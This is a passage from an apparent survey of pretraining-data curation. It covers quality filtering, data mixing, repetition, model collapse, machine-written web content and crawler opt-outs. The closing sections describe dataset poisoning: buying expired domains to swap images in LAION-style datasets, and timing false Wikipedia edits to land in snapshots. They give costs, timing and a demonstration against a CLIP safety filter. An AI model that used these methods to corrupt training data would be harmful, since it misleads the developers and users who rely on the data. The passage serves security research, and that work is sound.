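Ettinger and colleagues deduplicate across all crawls, though they accept that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that deduplication discards it. Their mixing step later repeats pages according to their quality scores instead.

### What a quality classifier prefers

A quality classifier learns from examples of good text, so whoever picks the examples decides what "quality" means. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 200,000 good examples and used the same number of random web pages as bad ones. The classifier looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words, so it is fast enough to score billions of pages but cannot check whether a page is true. The table shows the results of changing only the good examples and keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages each time. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion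 tokens.

| Good examples | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia only | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The instructions and answers in the first row come from OpenHermes 2.5, which consists mostly of conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The explanations come from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. Dolma 3's classifier uses both sources and adds two more collections of chatbot conversations. Web pages therefore score higher if they read like a chatbot's answers.

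More obvious signs of quality worked less well. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the winning classifier raised the Core score from 27.5 to 30.2, whereas choosing pages by how likely other pages are to link to them lowered it to 26.1. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality had limited use in choosing training pages.

Penedo and colleagues defined quality as educational value. They used Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and prompted it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings. Keeping only pages the classifier rated 3 or higher reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb-Edu. For models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, this filtering raised MMLU scores from 33%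 to 37% and ARC scores from 46% to 57%.

Such filters can improve test scores while making a model worse at predicting text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found that the FineWeb-Edu filter raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2% but raised perplexity on held-out text from 12.1 to 14.7. Under a scaling law that measures data quality by loss, such as the quality-aware law, this filter could therefore appear harmful.

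### Choosing topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues assigned every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A page on adjusting bicycle brakes, for example, might fall under "Home & Hobbies" and "Tutorial". They had a large language model label a sample of pages and trained small classifiers to label the rest. They then trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a regression to predict how well a model trained on a given mixture would do on a test.

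The best mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag were very different. MMLU benefited from much more science and technology, along with history, health, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, the regression gave more weight to hobbies, fashion and especially tutorials. Wettig and colleagues tested a compromise between the two by training 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens.

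| How they selected the pages | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a cleaned corpus | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| By topic and format | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| With the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, by topic and format | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| With the DCLM classifier | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| With the DCLM classifier, by topic and format | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

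Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone made models worse at HellaSwag, which depends on knowledge of everyday life. Also adjusting the mix of topics and formats more than reversed the loss. Much of the classifier's benefit comes from the topics and formats it favors. When Wettig and colleagues copied its proportions but picked pages at random within each category, they got 84% of its average gain. The same test gave only 35% for the DCLM classifier, which seems to depend more on picking the right pages within a category.

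Ettinger and colleagues used a similar method for Dolma 3, with proxy models of 30 million parameters. The resulting mixture of web text contains far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In 1-billion-parameter models, it reduced the loss on correct test answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, although results on 13 of the 54 tasks got slightly worse. Anything the 54 tasks don't measure has no influence on the mixture, so a hobbyist's page about brakes competes for space with text that improves test results.

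### Books, code, forums and other languages

Replacing a third of a corpus's web pages with other sources can fill gaps in even a clean corpus, but it can do more harm than good if the pages are already high quality. In the training data for Llama 1 and in RedPajama, 67% of the tokens came from Common Crawl and the rest from Wikipedia, books, research papers, GitHub and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Li and colleagues tried these proportions with 1.4-billion-parameter models. The extra sources raised Core by 2.2 points when the web pages came from C4 and by 1.4 points when they came from RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they came from DCLM-Baseline.

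This result depends on the tests, because Core mainly measures understanding of English. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, and they added datasets on both before training their largest model. The proportions within a source also matter. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues fixed code at 25% of a trial mixture and adjusted only the proportions of programming languages. The best mixture had more Python and less Java, and it modestly improved results on all but two coding tests.

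The evidence on forums is weaker. *OLMoE* tested adding Reddit discussions and FLAN, a collection of tasks with instructions, but found no consistent gain and offered no strong explanation. Ettinger and colleagues later found that FLAN helped with question answering when they added it in midtraining, so the stage of training at which a source is added may matter as much as the source itself.

None of these experiments measured the effect of adding other languages. FineWeb and Dolma 3 keep only English pages, and Li and colleagues list multilingual ability among the topics future versions of their competition should cover.

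### Filtering harder or repeating less

A stricter filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best filter depends on how much computing power a developer will use. The study used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, rather than language models. It started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a filter like LAION's, which keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions best fit their images. When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, filtering raised accuracy across 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points compared with using the full pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, the full pool gave better results. By then, a model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for pairs in the full pool.

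Goyal and colleagues describe the error y after n samples as

y = a n^b + d

where d is the error that no amount of data would remove. The exponent b is negative, and a more negative b means more useful data. They assume that repetition weakens it:

b(k + 1) = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b(k + 1) is the exponent for a sample used for the (k + 1)th time, and τ is the number of repetitions that halves its usefulness. If b starts at −0.2, doubling the number of samples removes about 13% of the reducible error. After τ repetitions, b is −0.1 and doubling removes only about 7%. Eventually, a mediocre new sample improves the model more than an excellent repeated one.

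Language models usually make far fewer passes over their data than CLIP models do. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to about four passes over a dataset are as good as new text, after which the benefit declines. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) disputes that one limit fits every dataset. In its experiments, models made up to 100 passes over datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and repetition remained useful for more passes on larger datasets. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that repeated data causes more overfitting in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, than in ordinary dense models.

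Lighter filters may work better for larger training runs, even when no pages are repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked pages by how closely they resembled test questions, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% in a single pass. The best share rose from 3% at 10^20 arithmetic operations to 30% at 10^23, perhaps because larger models can learn more from messy text. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' finding that keeping 10% of pages was better than keeping 15% or 20% at about 6 × 10^21 operations.

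However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran similar tests with quality classifiers and found no clear trend after allowing for random variation. It suggests that the other result relied too much on extrapolation. The other result's formula, in which the best share grows with the fourth root of compute, would raise 3% to only about 17% over that range, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

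*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the unfiltered pool gives the lowest loss once there is enough compute. A 15-million-parameter model was an exception. Even when it trained on as many as 100 billion tokens, the unfiltered pool showed no sign of overtaking four of the filtered datasets. The comparison uses loss, so it doesn't settle which data would give the best test scores.

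In most cases, the best choice is probably between strict filtering and no filtering. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* mixed strictly filtered and unfiltered text in five proportions. Using only new, unfiltered text was better than repeating strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter with some repetition was likely better than either. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that repeating DCLM-Baseline can be worse than one pass over the larger corpus it came from if a model has fewer than about 20 unique tokens per parameter.

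In a German experiment, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of information-rich pages produced better models than a single pass over 100 billion tokens of more varied text. This is consistent with the other findings, because 3.6 passes is below the point at which Muennighoff and colleagues saw the benefit of repetition decline.

In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues selected 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion and found that repeating the best pages, as Dolma 3 does, was better than using the top quarter once.

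Repetition also makes small experiments misleading. Suppose a 10-billion-token dataset makes up 10% of a mixture. A 100-billion-token trial would use it once, but a 6-trillion-token training run would use it 60 times. *Repetition Mismatch* argues that mixtures chosen in small trials can fail at full size for this reason. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in much the same order for small and large models, but they enlarged the data pool as the models grew, so the larger models didn't need more repetition.

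### What filters remove by mistake

Simple filtering rules can't distinguish unusual text from bad text. A rule against short lines would exclude many poems, as well as a parts list for a bicycle brake. C4's rule against curly brackets excludes many pages about programming, and a list of bad words can exclude medical pages along with pornography.

Classifiers make mistakes that are harder to notice. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a much smaller share of pages on business, law, entertainment and travel than FineWeb does. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while models trained on FineWeb were better at predicting tweets in African American English and text from 4chan and Gab, two sites notorious for abusive posts. A filter that selects writing that sounds like a lesson apparently removes informal writing, whether or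 not it is abusive.

This could be a reason to keep some toxic text, since a model that has read very little abuse may be bad at recognising it. But Penedo and colleagues measured only prediction, which is weak evidence of how well a model can moderate a forum.

Speakers of small languages lose the most when a corpus keeps only English. Filters may also disadvantage them in a multilingual corpus. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeated text makes training less efficient, but warned developers not to remove useful text from small languages or minority subjects just because it looks repetitive.

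Developers can also deliberately remove a subject from the training data to keep a model from learning about it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove its refusals to help with dangerous tasks. But if filtering kept the model from learning the dangerous material, whoever tampers with it has to supply the missing knowledge. The approach requires a filter that finds nearly every relevant page, and it doesn't stop a model from using information it looks up while answering.

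### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A developer can also keep a badly written page and have a language model rewrite it. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model paraphrase web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format, then trained new models on both the originals and the paraphrases. They attribute the resulting gains partly to cleaner text and partly to styles that resemble those of the tests used to evaluate the models.

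Rewriting takes computing power that a developer could use for more training. To account for this, *RePro* (2025) gave the same total computing power to a 1-billion-parameter model that trained only on original text. This was enough for four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion. The model trained with rewritten pages still did better in all five categories of tasks. RePro's rewriting method was also up to 87 times faster than an earlier one, so the computing power needed depends heavily on the method.

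Ettinger and colleagues tested many rewritten datasets for the midtraining stage of Olmo 3. In a typical test, they trained a model further on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with one trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text. Reddit discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores by 3 points, whereas *OLMoE* found no consistent gain from adding Reddit to pretraining. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

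Web pages about mathematics became even better training data when another model rewrote them. Training on one such dataset raised a model's scores by 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 27.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These gains are relative to the model before the extra training, so they include the benefit of training on more mathematics.

Some rewriting makes data worse. Ettinger and colleagues tested five kinds of rewritten pages from another corpus, Nemotron-CC, and found only the question-and-answer version useful. The other four, including condensed pages and lists of facts, performed worse than natural text.

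A rewriting model can introduce errors, and it may also preserve mistakes already on the page. If a cycling page gives a wrong instruction about brakes, a faithful paraphrase repeats it in clearer prose, and a classifier that judges style may then score the page higher. Relying too heavily on machine-written text also risks model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy.

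## Machine-written text and the shrinking supply of open web pages

Model collapse can occur when developers train each new model on the output of an earlier one. Rare cases can disappear by chance, so collapse can happen without an attacker or a mistake.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 100 web pages discuss bicycle brakes and one of them is about coaster brakes, which a rider works by pedalling backwards. A simple model learns only how often each type of brake comes up. It then writes 100 new pages and picks a type at random for each, with a 1% chance of coaster brakes. The next model learns from these 100 pages alone and writes another 100, and so on.

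The chance that none of the new pages is about coaster brakes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none is, the next model would give coaster brakes a probability of zero, and no later model could bring them back. If two or three of the new pages are about coaster brakes, the topic is safer for a while but can still disappear later. Overall, the topic is gone by the fifth generation about 73% of the time and by the tenth about 84% of the time.

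The common types drift too. Let V be the chance that two pages by the same model are about different types of brake. If each generation has n pages, the average V after t generations is

V_t = V_0 × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 pages per generation, V falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations, and eventually all pages cover the same type. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the equivalent for language models "total collapse", in which a model puts all its probability on a single token.

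Larger samples slow this down. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and examines how much data each round needs. In the brake example, if generation t writes 100 × t pages, V still shrinks to zero, though extremely slowly. Writing 100 × t² pages would preserve about 98% of V forever. The paper also finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, for example if each model consistently underestimates the rare types.

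Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that they trained models on data from earlier models and found that information about the real data gradually disappeared. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), they showed collapse from purely synthetic training data in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model.

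### Keeping the human text

Old pages don't disappear from the web whenever a new model comes out. If the original 100 brake pages stay in every training set, coaster brakes can't vanish completely.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) works this out for linear regression. Each round has T examples with d input variables and random noise of variance σ². If each round's data replace the previous data, the error after n rounds is

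n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise moves the fitted model 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² as much squared error, so the error becomes

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first round's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

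*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that models trained on accumulated data, where the damage is bounded, still do worse than models trained purely on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the Chinchilla law, the data term would level off above zero. Larger models can make this worse, though only up to a certain size relative to their data.

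These results conflict less than they seem to because, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* points out, researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. An error that levels off doesn't grow out of control, but it doesn't shrink with more data either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, but this doesn't necessarily mean that models will deteriorate until they are useless.

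The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. It also derives a lower bound on the damage from full replacement, and this bound at first grows with the square of the number of generations. In the brake example, variety at first falls roughly in proportion to the number of generations, so the square probably comes from the thesis's assumption about how errors compound.

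Most of this theory assumes that models train on unfiltered output from earlier models. But people who publish machine-written text often choose between several drafts or correct the one they use, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of such selection to future work. Developers have also obtained better models by training them on machine-rewritten web pages, so machine-written text isn't always harmful.

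### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best current estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. From a sample of 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl archives, they estimate that language models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

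| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central to the web's link structure | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Detectors make too many mistakes for researchers to simply count the pages they flag. The basic correction is

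true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 27% of English pages, catches 72.5% of machine-written ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then (27% − 4.5%) ÷ (72.5% − 4.5%), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation, in which the error rates vary between kinds of page.

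The study's main detector, an open model from Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages archived before 2022 as machine-written, and 28.5% of pages from that period that mixed English with another language. Hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text then. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years, which supports treating the open model's flags as mistakes.

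The estimate for pages without English is weaker. In a multilingual test, the open model caught only 36.3% of the machine-written text, which came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the tests covered. Visokay and colleagues ran another detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but by their model's estimates it did little better than chance on real web pages. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on one detector. It also counts human drafts that a language model edited, so the share of pages written entirely by machines is lower.

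The machine-written share of new pages is probably higher than 24%, because every crawl includes many pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. This may be consistent with the faster growth across the whole web, because sites on the edges of the link structure, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, accounted for about 79% of the increase since 2021, and few of them publish articles. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of roughly 40% for articles on Medium and Quora and over 5% for new English Wikipedia entries, so the share in any one source can differ greatly from the web-wide average.

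It is also weak evidence about the makeup of a finished training corpus. The last crawl in Dolma 3 dates from the end of 2024, when the rates above imply a share of about 11%, and most of the corpus's crawls are older. Curation could raise or lower the share. Quality classifiers trained on chatbot conversations may favour machine-written pages, but this is an untested guess.

*Position* (2026) argues that model collapse harms small languages most, since synthetic text can more easily outnumber a small amount of human text. It adds that filters for synthetic text may delete unusual human writing. The false positives on mixed-language pages give this second concern some support, because removing every page the open detector flagged would discard more than a quarter of the human-written ones.

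### The "brain rot" experiments

People also write plenty of bad text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether social-media junk does lasting harm to a model that has already been trained. They continued pretraining four chat models on posts from Twitter (now X), then briefly trained each one on instructions.

In the main experiment, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes over it. The table shows scores on ARC's harder questions, which the models were told to reason through step by step, and on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

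| Model | ARC, control | ARC, junk | RULER, control | RULER, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Every model got worse, but the study's headline numbers come from Llama, whose results are much worse than those of the two larger Qwen models. Llama often answered without reasoning first, perhaps because it had picked up the style of short posts. But post length doesn't fully explain the decline, because when Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, Llama still scored 54.1 on ARC after training on popular posts, compared with 70.7 after training on unpopular ones. They don't have a firm explanation for this difference.

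They also had a language model sort posts by content quality, which had a smaller effect. Llama scored 67.7 on ARC after training on the low-quality posts and 76.6 after training on the high-quality ones. Replacing 20% of the low-quality posts with high-quality ones removed the difference.

Fortune (2025) reported that junk brought out "psychopathy" in the models. On a multiple-choice personality test, Llama scored 75.7 for psychopathy after training on junk and 39.7 after training on control posts. But none of the Qwen models scored above 13 after training on the same junk.

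Later training repaired part of the damage. Xing and colleagues gave Llama 50,000 instruction examples, ten times as many as before. It then trailed the original model by 9 points on RULER, down from about 23, but still trailed by about 17 points on ARC, down from 20. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped less. These are small amounts of training, so the results don't show that the damage is permanent.

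Fortune noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers' own follow-up tests provide more specific reasons for caution. When they trained Llama on ordinary filtered web text (C4) instead of tweets, its ARC score still fell from 77.2 to 66.6, more than half the drop they saw after training on junk. Social-media text did have a clear effect on RULER, where Llama scored 90.3 after training on C4 and 76.4 after training on randomly chosen tweets.

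The size of the decline also depends on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, Llama's RULER score was 87.6 after training on junk and 91.9 after training on control posts, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 19 at the usual rate. At ten times the usual rate, even training on the control posts cut the score to 40.3. Xing and colleagues studied continued training, and they acknowledge that other text might dilute the junk when a developer trains a model from scratch.

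### Sites that shut out AI crawlers

Meanwhile, some site owners are withdrawing their pages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that growing demand would exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Crawler restrictions could exhaust it sooner.

Most site owners use robots.txt, which *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) calls an honour-based system because a crawler can ignore it. The large developers seem to comply. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed it.

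In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, recorded the rules that sites set for the crawlers of five AI developers and several web archives, and graded them from no restriction to a complete ban. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, summarises the results alongside later counts and adds a crawl of 3.4 million sites in five European countries. The table combines these findings.

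| Sites | Year of count or study | Share with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries | 2023 | 48% block OpenAI's crawlers |
| 2,000 largest domains in three training corpora, by tokens | 2024 | 26.5% have restrictive rules |
| Random domains from the same corpora | 2024 | 3.4% have restrictive rules |
| Most popular million sites among Chrome users | 2025 | 10.6% fully block OpenAI's GPTBot |
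| Czech sites in Common Crawl | 2026 | 3.82% opt out of AI training |
| German sites in Common Crawl | 2026 | 0.70% opt out of AI training |

In the table, large and popular sites restrict crawlers far more often than ordinary ones, so counting sites understates how much text developers lose. Because the studies define restrictions differently, the table can't show a trend over time.

Many site owners never chose to opt out. Lawenda found that 78% of Czech opt-outs came from the default settings of shop software or hosting companies, so one company's decision can opt out thousands of sites. The European rates are probably too low, since sites that block Common Crawl don't appear in lists drawn from its archive. Lawenda compared the Slovak list with a random sample of registered domains and found that the list missed about a third of opt-outs.

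Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the copies it has already made. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined sites in CommonPool, an image and text dataset built from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that mention Common Crawl's crawler. The paper suggests that owners added these rules after the crawler had archived their pages. Restrictions therefore mainly affect recent text. A developer can still train on a 2019 article from a newspaper that now blocks crawlers, but may need other sources for this year's events.

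### What is left to crawl

The best evidence that better sites are more likely to bar AI crawlers comes from news. Lawenda cites a study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, which found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Popularity alone didn't explain the difference. If a developer started with 100 sites of each kind and all these bans applied to its crawler, it would keep 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites. The real imbalance for any one developer is smaller because some sites bar only its competitors' crawlers.

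Whether this makes finished training corpora worse has to be inferred. Filters remove some of the bad sites, developers can license news articles, and older archives still contain the reputable sites. Restrictions would also barely change the overall share of machine-written pages. The most central sites have the least machine-written text, but they hold only 2.7% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted, so losing all of them would raise the overall share by about 0.3 percentage points.

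It is even less clear whether the remaining pages are easier for outsiders to add text to. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, its edited articles leave the supply, so a larger share of the remaining text comes from sites with less supervision. But its comment section leaves too, and Visokay and colleagues note that many big social networks are already missing from Common Crawl because they require a login or block crawlers. Settling the question would require counting the sites that let strangers post and checking each site's crawler rules.

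## How outsiders get content into web-scraped datasets

Outsiders can edit Wikipedia or comment on pages that other people own. They may also be able to take over a site, even one that doesn't allow comments, if its owner lets the domain name expire. These routes give an attacker very different amounts of control. The researchers who measured them did not plant anything in a real dataset.

### Buying the addresses in a dataset

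Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures from the original sites. If a bicycle shop in the dataset closes and someone else buys its expired domain, the buyer can put different pictures at the old addresses, and anyone who downloads the dataset later gets those pictures with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content at the same address. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, but can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

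Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets. Seven contain images with captions, and the three oldest contain photographs of faces with names. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Then they checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated how many images someone could control by spending $1,000 on domains, starting with those that had the most images per dollar.

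| Dataset | Released | Addresses (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
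| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The figures in the last two columns are minimums. The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from slides for a talk on the work by Carlini and colleagues. The first three datasets together make up LAION-5B.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, this is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the image addresses.

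An attack on an old list only matters if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for a year. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers. The researchers counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, including some from all six domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. Over six months, more than 800 downloads met this test. The true number is probably higher, since the test misses anyone who splits a download across several IP addresses. It also misses people who download only part of a dataset, as most people seem to do with the lists that contain billions of images.

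Carlini and colleagues returned a "file not found" error for every image request. Download programs skip missing files, so the datasets were the same as if nobody had bought the domains. The researchers also posted a notice on each home page explaining the study and offering to return the domain to its previous owner.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested an attack on a local copy of LAION-400M, which the researchers used to train a CLIP model. For each of ten categories, such as apples, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the category with one unrelated picture. The trained model misclassified that picture in six of the ten cases. They also paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on CLIP, then flagged nine of the ten as unsuitable.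 Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset, and all the replaced images came from domains that were cheap to buy. An attacker who can't change the captions can therefore still poison a dataset by replacing images that already have useful captions.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and content. They found one, now owned by a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they found no such domain, but about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. A small attack would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes, so this is only moderate evidence that nobody had tried.

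### What has changed in these datasets

A maintainer can detect swapped images by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one. The hash is a short code computed from the image file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

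Publishing hashes does little unless people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Checking also shrinks the dataset. CC-3M originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably just been resized or compressed. A developer who checks hashes therefore loses most of the images still available to protect against an attack that nobody has seen in practice.

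Reviewers for the security conference that published the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no flaw in established defences. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the paper's first release, though less than 0.25% of each was on expired domains.

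LAION has since withdrawn LAION-5B for an unrelated reason. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION also took down LAION-400M and called the removal temporary. LAION (2024) released a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links, which researchers must request access to. It reuses image hashes that LAION had computed in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. LAION argues that these hashes keep unknown images out of training sets, which is true for developers who check the images they download against them.

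When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it stressed that its datasets contain only links to the public web (LAION, 2023). Anyone who kept a copy of the links can still download whatever they now lead to, and LAION has urged laboratories that use the old version to switch.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers who use its content have to rely on snapshots. An attacker can try to time a false edit so that a snapshot captures it before editors revert it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

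Timing an edit to get into a Wikipedia snapshot requires knowing when the article will be copied. When Carlini and colleagues did their study, a new snapshot of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software copied articles in a fixed order and at about the same pace each time, so each article was copied about as long after the start as in the previous snapshot. A public page showed when the snapshot had started.

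The snapshots don't record when each article was copied, so Carlini and colleagues inferred the time from the edits each snapshot included. For example, if a snapshot includes an edit from 14:05 but not one from 14:50, the article must have been copied between those times. They narrowed these windows using edits to neighbouring articles. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were correct to within about 30 minutes.

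They also measured how long bad edits last, using 18 months of edits and the comments that editors leave when they undo something. Editors undid half of the bad edits within about five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and around 10% more than a day. These delays leave a generous margin for an attacker who can predict an article's turn to within an hour. The figures exclude edits that nobody ever undid, and an attacker whose false claim is subtle enough to escape notice doesn't need to time it at all.

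An edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, or if it comes so early that editors undo it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would avoid both problems:

share = average over articles of (chance that nobody undoes the edit before the copy) × (1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0)

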